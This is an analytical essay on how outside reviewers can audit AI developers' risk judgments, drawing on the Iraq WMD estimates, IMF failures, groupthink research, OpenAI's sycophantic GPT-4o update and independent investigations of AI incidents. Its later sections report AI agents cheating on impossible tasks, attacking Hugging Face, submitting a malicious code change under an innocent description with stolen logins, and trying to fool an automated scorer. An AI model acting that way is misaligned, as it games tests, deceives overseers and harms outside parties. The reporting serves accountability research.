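In November 1990, American agencies estimated that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War the following year, they discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far broader than they had thought, and that Iraq "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". They had also failed to identify some of Iraq's chemical weapons stores.

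The WMD Commission found that this shock made analysts determined not to underestimate Iraq again. They had learned that Iraq could hide a large programme, so a lack of evidence no longer reassured them. The September 11 attacks strengthened the fear of missing a threat. The introduction to the October 2002 estimate reminded readers how much the agencies had missed before 1991. Butler's committee found that overreaction to earlier errors also tended to affect British assessments.

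However, overcorrection cannot be the whole explanation. In December 2000, almost ten years after learning the lesson of 1991, the American agencies still reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear programme. The lesson probably did most of its harm later, by making analysts too ready to believe weak evidence such as the tubes.

The discoveries of 1991 showed the analysts that they could see very little of what Iraq was doing, which should have led them to widen their estimates in both directions. Instead, they raised their estimate of Iraq's chemical stocks from between 10 and 100 tonnes to between 100 and 500. A range from zero to 500 tonnes would have reflected their uncertainty better and included the true amount.

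Becoming less certain about a very small probability usually means raising it, as Anthropic did with its misalignment rating in August 2026. That increase was not necessarily an overcorrection, though starting to treat every clean test as proof that a model was hiding something would be.

### Did new standards make analysts more accurate?

In 2004 Congress required the intelligence agencies to evaluate the quality of their analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203 and later replaced it with *Analytic Standards* (2015).

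The directive sets nine standards for analysts' reports, which the National Intelligence University (2024) has examined. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions, and consider alternatives. They must also address what matters to the reader, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, make accurate judgments, and use visual material where it helps. Several of these standards correspond to faults in the Iraq estimate, which assigned confidence levels such as "moderate" without explaining them.

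Directive 203 also defines terms of likelihood as probability ranges. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, and the lowest band, "almost no chance", means 1–5%. These definitions would have prevented some misunderstandings about Iraq, but the scale is too coarse for an AI developer's risk reports because it has no terms to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe from a one-in-a-million chance.

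An analyst could also follow the standards without questioning a mistaken belief. The October 2002 estimate expressed some uncertainty, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that in some cases it suggested Iraq's programmes might be even larger than the agencies thought. An analyst might also satisfy the standard on alternatives by comparing two theories about where the weapons were, without considering that there might be none.

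ODNI developed a rating scale to check whether reports meet the standards. *The ODNI Rating Scale* (Van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the scale is reliable, meaning that different raters give similar scores, and valid, meaning that it measures the quality of the analysis. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Its two controlled experiments found practical limits on how reliably people can apply the standards.

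Averaging several raters' scores should help. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, from 0 to 1, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* similar, independent raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, averaging the scores of three such raters raises it to about 0.67, and averaging five raises it to about 0.77. But averaging cannot make the scale valid. Raters could agree perfectly that a report was well written and well reasoned when its main conclusion was wrong.

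There seems to be no public evidence that Directive 203 has made American intelligence judgments more accurate. Mandel and Barnes's scoring of Canadian forecasts shows how someone could test whether it has. Raters who did not know the outcomes could score a large random sample of old reports against the directive's standards, and other people could score the forecasts in those reports against what happened. If better-rated reports had no better Brier scores on questions of similar difficulty, an agency would have little reason to expect the standards to reduce wrong judgments, though they might still make reports clearer and easier to review.

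## How can a review detect groupthink?

The Senate committee, the Butler Review and the IMF's evaluators all blamed groupthink for the failures they examined, mostly meaning that everyone had believed the same thing. *After the Butler Report* (Davis and Persbo, 2004) reports that the Senate committee described a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and that Butler described "the development of a prevailing wisdom". But people can share a mistaken belief without anyone keeping quiet about a doubt, and in that case protecting dissenters won't help. A reviewer therefore needs to find out whether anyone had doubts they didn't voice.

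### Janis's theory

The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, and the psychologist Irving Janis developed a theory of it in the early 1970s. Janis thought members of a close group could want agreement so badly that they stopped judging the alternatives realistically. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out his theory as a causal chain. Certain conditions lead a group to seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms. The symptoms lead to seven defects in how the group decides, which make a good result unlikely.

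| Stage | What Janis expected |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Moderate or high cohesion, which is always necessary. Groupthink is likelier if the group is also insulated, has a partial leader, lacks methodical procedures or has members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also makes it likelier, either from an outside threat with little hope of improving on the leader's solution, or from low self-esteem after recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma. |
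| Symptoms | An illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's own morality, shared rationalisations, stereotypes of outsiders, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information |
| Defects | Too few alternatives considered, too few objectives considered, no second look at the preferred choice, no second look at rejected ones, a poor search for information, biased use of it, and no contingency plans |

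Janis later wrote that an investigator had to find practically all of the symptoms, not just a few, along with the conditions and the defects. Few people who use the term "groupthink" apply this test. Davis and Persbo, for example, concluded that many of the symptoms were prevalent in Britain before the Iraq war, but left open whether an illusion of invulnerability had influenced the government's decisions.

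### Evidence for and against the theory

Janis developed the theory from a few American decisions that ended in disaster, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and two that went well. Others have since applied it mainly to disasters. The Los Angeles Times article *Groupthink Viewed as Culprit in Move to War* (2004) lists the Bay of Pigs, Vietnam, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and Iraq. Such a list can't show that groupthink causes failure, because groups that succeeded may have behaved the same way. Aldag and Fuller also cite evidence that people who know a decision turned out badly infer that the group must have worked badly.

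The most rigorous historical study of groupthink is by Tetlock and colleagues (1992), described in Esser's review of the field, *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998). They used published accounts of ten decisions to profile how each group had worked, then compared these profiles with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's verdicts on all seven of his original cases, but two decisions he had suspected of groupthink did not fit the pattern, including the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. This suggests that a careful group can fail, and that the method did not label every failure as groupthink. Still, the accounts were written after the outcomes were known.

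Tetlock and colleagues also tested the causal chain and found that faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, but cohesion and stress were not. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies and similarly found little support for cohesion as a cause. In one study, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. Esser found fairly consistent evidence that directive leaders contribute to groupthink. Their groups tended to discuss fewer facts and solutions.

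Aldag and Fuller point out that even the result on leadership is partly circular, because a leader who discourages people from exploring alternatives will almost by definition produce a group that considers too few. The experiments they reviewed also used students working on hypothetical or simulated problems. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that after almost 40 years researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

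A reviewer should ask whether the most senior person spoke first and whether the group followed a set procedure, rather than treat friendship among a developer's safety staff as a warning sign. Esser describes a study of the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. The jury met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, which the researchers attributed mainly to its methodical procedures.

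### Four explanations for a shared mistake

When a whole group gets a risk wrong, there are at least four possible explanations, and each should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What a reviewer would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed doubt | People were more worried in private notes and estimates than in meetings, and objections disappeared between drafts. | Private and public views match. |
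| Shared information | Everyone relied on the same few sources or tests, and outsiders who used them made the same mistake. | People with the same information reached different conclusions. |
| Shared incentives | Those with more to gain from a conclusion were more likely to accept it, and most errors were in the convenient direction. | People with nothing at stake made the same mistake. |
| A reasonable inference that was wrong | People with different interests reached the conclusion separately, answered objections and stated their uncertainty. | Someone raised a good objection that nobody answered. |

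These explanations can overlap. An incentive may make people hide their doubts, or it may stop them from having any. Esser describes a study in which McCauley looked for this difference in six decisions attributed to groupthink. In two of them, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, some members had agreed in public without being convinced. In the other four, McCauley concluded that members had come to believe what the group believed.

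### Self-censorship at the IMF

IMF staff gave unusually direct evidence of suppressed doubt. They feared for their careers, and most who answered a survey on research said their conclusions had to align with the IMF's views, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. Governments asked the IMF to replace members of the teams assessing them in only a few cases, but staff across the organisation knew about them.

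There is also good evidence that staff sincerely shared the same beliefs. The evaluators thought most staff expected markets to regulate themselves and considered crises unlikely in rich countries. Staff who believed this had no doubts to suppress. Most financial experts outside the IMF also missed the crisis, and fear of the IMF's managers can't explain their mistake.

People may also have voiced doubts that nobody took into account. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported that in the 2009 survey of one department, fewer than a third of staff agreed that the department could make itself heard when the IMF reviewed its policy papers and main reports. This problem calls for a better review process, since encouraging people to speak up does little good if nobody uses what they say.

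Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011) argues that conformity at international organisations comes mainly from pressure to keep to an agreed message, because admitting past mistakes can threaten their legitimacy and funding. If so, hiring people with more varied backgrounds would change little. The IMF could test this by comparing how often such recruits disagree in writing during their first and third years. According to *Some IMF staff work unduly influenced despite strong safeguards*, another IMF review years after the crisis still found that the organisation's culture did "not sufficiently incentivize staff to voice dissenting views".

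The IMF's mistake probably had several causes, but nobody can say how much each contributed. Working that out would require private estimates that staff made in 2006, before they knew what was coming.

### Different conclusions about Iraq

Several countries' intelligence services thought that Iraq had banned weapons, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand shared much of their intelligence. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the inference was reasonable than if each had made it separately, and reviewers can learn more from the disagreements.

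*History of military intelligence* (Moore, 2020) describes a study which found that Canadian analysts had largely the same information as their allies but were mostly sceptical. This counts against shared information as a full explanation. The finding should be treated with some caution because Alan Barnes, who wrote the study, had directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian assessment unit. Many of the documents were heavily redacted, so he reconstructed some of the main judgments from the memories of the people involved, which hindsight bias could have made too flattering.

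CKOM reports that Canada also withheld the unit's Iraq assessments from its allies to avoid uncomfortable disagreements with American intelligence. American analysts therefore never had to respond to the assessments, and a reviewer searching only American files would not have found them.

Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation stayed sceptical about Iraq throughout, while the assessments of another Australian agency, the Office of National Assessments, became "more assertive and less qualified" from September 13, 2002, according to the Parliament of Australia. The Strategist's *Iraq lessons learned* recounts that a parliamentary committee thought the change so sudden that the office might have been responding, at least unconsciously, to "policy running strong". The office was part of the prime minister's department, so incentives are a plausible explanation. A reviewer could test this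 by listing every report that reached each agency in early September. If both received the same reports and only one changed its view, new information is unlikely to be the reason.

The countries also treated dissent differently. American estimates could record dissent, but recording it did not ensure that anyone acted on it. Air Force intelligence disputed the claim that Iraq would use drones to attack American cities with biological weapons, and the Senate committee found that the Air Force's objection was sidelined, according to Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004). The British Joint Intelligence Committee issued a single agreed position with no note of dissent, so readers could not tell whether everyone had agreed. Some of the government's own defence intelligence experts could not see important evidence.

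The date of an error can also help separate the possible explanations for it. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that before 2002 the American agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but already overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. The 2002 campaign for war can't have caused that earlier error, which probably owed more to Iraq's past behaviour and the lack of new information. Incentives more plausibly explain the confidence that analysts added later.

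### What a reviewer can measure

The most useful evidence is a set of private estimates made before the group met. Suppose six employees each write down the chance that criminals will use a new model for serious fraud within six months. At the meeting, a senior manager speaks first and suggests 2%. The next day, the employees estimate the chance again, anonymously and without discussing it.

| Employee | Before the meeting | At the meeting | The next day, in private |
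|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| C | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| D | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| E | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| F | 15% | 4% | 12% |
| Average | 7% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 14 points | 3 points | 11 points |

The minutes would show six people in close agreement on about 2.5%, but their private estimates had barely changed. Three of the six privately gave estimates above 5% on both days. If the company requires extra safeguards above that level, those three thought the model needed them, and none of them said so at the meeting.

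If the private estimates had stayed near 2.5% the next day, the employees would have been persuaded, and the reviewer would need to find out what persuaded them. A new test result could justify the change. If the manager gave no reasons, the six estimates are hardly more evidence than the manager's alone. One experiment that Esser reviewed found a similar gap between public and private views. Groups with directive leaders accepted the leader's solution, but their members agreed with it less in private.

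Such records would also have helped with Anthropic's staff survey on automated research. A second, anonymous survey could have shown whether the five employees Anthropic asked to explain their answers had really changed their minds.

Reviewers should also track how opinions spread out or converge over several weeks. Opinions often converge for good reasons as evidence comes in, so reviewers should check what happened just before each convergence. Convergence is reassuring if it follows a test result rather than an announcement of the launch date.

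A reviewer should be able to trace who raised each objection, who answered it, what evidence they gave and whether the objection appears in the final report. It is a worse sign if objections stop appearing than if many are overruled, which is not a bad sign if somebody gave reasons. The reviewer should also trace objections raised against decisions that turned out well.

Three of the experiments in Esser's review measured self-censorship directly by giving each member facts that nobody else had and recording whether the member shared them. A reviewer can do something similar by listing what only one participant knew before a meeting, then checking whether it came up. The reviewer should also list who was absent. Anthropic overlooked its contractors' platforms, for example, so it would help to know whether anyone who ran those platforms had seen a draft of the report.

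The reviewer should also check whether the group wrote down, before deciding, what evidence would change its conclusion. Without such a record, people can explain away each new warning and not notice they are doing it.

Questionnaires are a weaker tool. Esser found that one commercial questionnaire had reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.46 for the eight separate symptoms, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Esser recommends asking people whether they held back their own doubts, since they can't know what their colleagues held back. The questionnaire should also ask whether they thought everyone agreed. If six of ten people had private doubts and nine thought the group was unanimous, the unanimity was an illusion. The best time to ask is before anyone knows the outcome.

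### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the group. Davis and Persbo recommended this for intelligence agencies. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that they thought came from three other people, but that the researchers had written. Two of the supposed people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some versions, the third argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed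 their thoughts about the case.

Participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view, while those who faced sincere dissent thought more broadly. A second experiment measured the number and quality of people's solutions. Sincere dissenters again did better than devil's advocates, even when the advocate was known to hold the assigned view. Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking in a way that a role-player can't.

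These experiments measured how people think, not how accurately they judge risks. Still, appointing a critic does not show that a developer heard its staff's real doubts. The reviewer should find out whether anyone sincerely disagreed, and whether the critic's objections ever changed a rating or delayed a release.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release it.

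Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these concerns but released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

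Missing information is a better explanation for OpenAI's decision than suppressed doubt. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. At least some of the testers' concerns did reach the people who decided, which makes suppressed doubt a less obvious explanation.

The decision also rested on a poor inference that staff could have noticed before the release. The update was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests used the same kind of ratings. A model that flatters people may well score highly in both training and testing. If a flattering model and a sound one are equally likely to please users, a good A/B result should not reduce the testers' doubts.

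A reviewer would need the testers' original notes to know how serious their doubts were, because "slightly off" might be their own wording or a milder summary. Notes on earlier updates matter too, as OpenAI had released five major ones since May 2024. If testers had felt uneasy about most of them and nothing had gone wrong, the decision to set aside their unease this time would be easier to understand. OpenAI does not mention competition or a deadline, but a company might leave these out of a public explanation even if they influenced the decision.

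OpenAI promised to block future releases over such concerns, even when the measurements look good. That is a sensible change, but it depends on testers being willing to raise concerns that could delay a launch.

### Shared beliefs, equity and release dates

Employees of AI developers often own shares in the company, work towards release dates and hold similar beliefs about AI. Any of these could make their risk ratings too low, but a reviewer should treat each as a hypothesis to test.

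To test whether owning equity affects risk estimates, a reviewer could compare the private estimates of people who saw the same evidence but own very different amounts of stock. A difference would not prove that equity was the cause, because long-serving staff may own more shares and also know more. The evidence would be stronger if large shareholders were less worried than their colleagues only about risks that could delay a release.

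If pressure to release a model lowers its risk ratings, a larger share of changes to draft ratings should be downward just before launches than at other times. Suppose 12 of the 14 changes in the two weeks before launches were downward, compared with seven of 14 at other times. If upward and downward changes were equally likely and independent, at least 12 of 14 would be downward less than 1% of the time. But engineers often finish safeguards just before a launch, which can justify a lower rating, so the reviewer would have to read the reasons for each change.

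Shared beliefs are harder to detect because nobody experiences them as pressure. Outside evaluators have no equity in the developer, so when they agree with its judgment, as METR did with Anthropic's rating for automated research, that is some evidence that equity doesn't explain the judgment. But outside evaluators may share the developer's assumptions about AI. A reviewer could show the same evidence to specialists from another field and see which assumptions they question.

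Employees might reply that people at these companies argue all the time, and there is some evidence that they do. Senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides of its August 2026 rating, and two OpenAI employees reportedly complained to executives about poor monitoring. Frequent argument makes the simplest form of groupthink, in which people silently conform, less likely.

A group can argue hard about details while nobody questions its main assumption. McCauley thought this happened in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Janis had used as his model of good decision-making. President Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed that the United States needed a tough military response, then carefully considered which kind. A developer's staff could likewise argue for weeks about which safeguards a model needs without asking whether to release it at all. The reviewer should therefore list what people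 argued about and count how often an objection raised a risk rating or delayed a release. If objections regularly had these effects, groupthink is a poor explanation for the mistake, and the reviewer should look harder at the information the staff relied on.

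## Who should carry out the review, and what must they see?

The company whose judgment is in question holds the private estimates, early drafts and unanswered objections. A reviewer therefore needs either the company's cooperation or the legal power to obtain them without it. Even a reviewer who is financially independent of the company may still have to let it delete passages from the report.

### Five parts of independence

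Readers can check who appoints and pays the reviewer, who sets the scope, which records and staff the reviewer has access to, who controls redaction and wording, and who decides whether to publish the review. The usual arrangements differ a good deal between kinds of reviewer.

| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays | Who sets the scope | Access | Who controls wording | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
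| Internal team | Managers | Managers | Usually the best | Managers | Managers |
| Board committee | The board | The board | Whatever it knows to ask for | The committee | The board |
| Permanent evaluation office | The governing board | Mostly the office | Broad, under standing rules | The office | Usually the governing board |
| Hired outsider | Usually the company | A contract | Whatever the contract allows | The outsider, subject to the contract | Depends on the contract |
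| Public investigator | The government | The law and the investigator | Often backed by legal powers | The investigator | The investigator |

An internal team knows where to look, and it can be critical even though it works for the developer. Anthropic had its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each review one of its sabotage reports, using evidence beyond the published text. Both accepted the company's rating but doubted parts of the argument for it. But managers can shelve an internal review, and outsiders may never learn that it existed.

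A board committee can give orders to executives, but its members may be reviewing a decision they approved. This would be less of a problem for Anthropic's board than for most, since it normally learns of a release decision after it is made. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. The Trust can order an outside review, so the decision to hold one does not rest with the executives who approved the original rating.

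A permanent office, like the one that evaluated the IMF, can examine years when nothing went wrong as well as disasters. Companies rarely hire an outside firm to review such years, so a permanent office is probably the best way to review false alarms and lucky guesses.

The obvious worry about a hired outside reviewer is that the developer is paying them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that it conceded when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) extended the company's policy, which already restricted financial ties, to cover operational dependence. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but an employee whose job is to keep Anthropic happy may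 still worry about losing it.

### Public investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and Congress funds it. The NTSB can demand records, and it writes and publishes its own findings. It can't punish anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Staff at the organizations it investigates therefore have less to fear from its conclusions than from a prosecutor's.

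After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the NTSB also reviewed Boeing's earlier safety assessment of a system that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. Its simulator tests had reproduced the nose movement but not the sensor failure that caused it in the crashes. That failure also set off several alerts, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how they would affect pilots. Someone could have pointed out this gap in the tests before the crashes drew attention to it.

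The Cyber Safety Review Board was the nearest American equivalent for computer security. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members came from government and the technology industry. It had no power to demand records, but in 2024 it still found that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of the intrusion. Microsoft admitted the mistake to the board about two months later, then took about four more months to correct it in public.

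In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board depended on an executive order and the department's support, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board exists under a law that only Congress can repeal. Making reviewers independent of the company under review does little good if the government can dismiss them before they finish.

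No such body investigated the attack on Hugging Face. As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did, and it let outside researchers in voluntarily.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

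They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. None of the questions concerned what anyone at OpenAI had known or decided. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation process and its planned remedies.

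Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full report, gives the period in scope as July 7 to 13. The full report starts the period on June 26, although virtually all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. On June 27, the on-call staff advised letting a test continue. This advice fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators did not examine it because none of their questions covered it. A developer that wants its judgments reviewed has to include them in the questions, because widening the range of dates is not enough.

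The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, found with a simpler search for agents that used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300, most of which the investigators had only for the last two days. Until then, they had mistaken the name of the agent that organised much of the activity for the name of a project phase.

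To check how complete their evidence was, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Someone reviewing human decisions could do the same by drawing 100 random staff messages about a model and checking how many appear in the file the company handed over. If 12 are missing, the company has left out roughly 12% of the record, and the reviewer should find out what those 12 have in common.

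### What the outsiders found

Fortune reported that OpenAI's 37-page report and the investigators' 91-page report came out on the same day. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims.

Their report describes the agents' instructions, which OpenAI's report left out. The agents were told to use only one specified weakness in each target program and warned that any other approach would fail. This counts against the excuse that the agents were only doing what the test required.

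It also explains more fully why they attacked. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI never ran such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

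In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported that the agents were trying to steal test solutions. Which explanation is right affects what a reviewer should ask. If the agents were only trying to get the answers, a reviewer would ask how well OpenAI had protected those answers. If impossible tasks led the agents to explore, the reviewer should also ask whether anyone knew, when OpenAI approved a run with tens of thousands of agents, how many tasks were impossible.

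### Did the terms set a good precedent?

Wijk and colleagues think their investigation set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, and extended their planned two days to six when they pointed out gaps in the data. It also supplied over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. If companies expect outsiders to embarrass them, they may stop inviting any, which would leave the public with only the companies' own accounts.

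However, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The private version of the report had over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators could still disclose whether the public version left out anything important, and they wrote that it did not, except where noted.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI also made the final decisions about the questions, the dates and the data, and could decline to invite the same people again. The investigators admit they worried about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more believable, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that worry.

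If the precedent is good, later reviews should have better terms. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model under an agreement that required the company's approval before publication. By August 2026, OpenAI could only redact the text of the Hugging Face report. Anthropic could still veto METR's review of its August rating for misalignment, but by the time that review came out, the company had announced a new arrangement without a veto. The terms have clearly improved, though that summer's run of embarrassing incidents may have contributed more than any precedent.

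### What METR asks for, and what it got at Anthropic

In July, METR proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers. Investigators would establish what the models did, what safeguards were in place, and whether the models would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then identify what in training caused the behaviour and assess whether the developer's planned fixes address those causes.

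METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also see how a model behaves when parts of its training data are removed. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could supply the basic facts sooner. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the activity, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

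Most of this access is to models. To review a risk judgment, reviewers also need to see the drafts, estimates, alerts and approvals behind it, and to interview the people who made it. The team at OpenAI spoke in depth to nine researchers, whose role was to explain the incident and the data. Reviewers should also be able to search the records themselves, because they can't request a document they don't know exists.

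METR's later agreement with Anthropic, on the four break-ins by Claude models, comes closer to what METR proposed. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. Anthropic wrote that the two could agree to extend the first eight weeks, and that it intended to give METR as long as METR needed. If those weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended in early November. METR's publications of October 20 and November 5 dealt with Anthropic's risk report and the pace of its research, not with the break-ins.

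In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools that its own risk teams use, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

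Even when reviewers get generous access, readers may be able to check little of the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic over eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this review, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

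Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and can't develop standards from judgments nobody else can inspect. A developer can disclose more in a retrospective review, because commercial secrets lose their value over time. It could agree at the start to restore redacted passages after 18 months unless it can give a specific reason not to.

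### AI models as reviewers

A Claude model also assessed Anthropic's August risk report. The published assessment included criticisms of the report and a statement of the model's conflict of interest. This conflict is serious because Anthropic trained the model, and the report was partly about whether such models can be trusted.

Criticism from such a reviewer is worth more than approval. If a model points out that two pages contradict each other, anyone with both pages can check, but its approval is only as reliable as the model itself. Suppose an honest model would approve 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones. Its approval would then triple the odds that a report is sound. If there is a 20% chance that the model is biased and would approve 90% of reports whether or not they are sound, its approval would only about double those odds.

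Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI reviewers because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than they could fully check. One copy missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

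Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of Sol review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also judged that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

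A developer can estimate how many errors a model misses by planting some. Suppose staff insert 20 errors into a copy of a risk report, and the model finds 15 of them along with nine real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the report probably contains 12 real errors, and the model has missed three. This works for contradictions and wrong figures, but not for things the report leaves out. A model given only Anthropic's February report could hardly have discovered that 50,000 contractors were exempt from the filters.

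### Do outsiders know enough, and can they afford to be harsh?

Developers can fairly object that outsiders don't understand the work. The NTSB deals with this by borrowing specialists from airlines and manufacturers to help establish the facts under its direction. It doesn't let them write the analysis, and it excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers. A developer's engineers could explain what an alert meant and correct factual errors in a draft, but have no say in the verdict. If the engineers still disagreed, the reviewers could print their reply, as the IMF's evaluators did.

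Dependence on future access is harder to fix. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close ties to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

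METR doesn't need the power to stop Anthropic, which SE Gyges rightly says it lacks, in order to review a past judgment. A reviewer mainly has to find out what happened and publish it. METR has repeatedly called Anthropic's arguments inadequate, which suggests that it is willing to criticise. However, it agreed each time that the risk was low, so nobody yet knows whether it would publish a finding that could delay a release.

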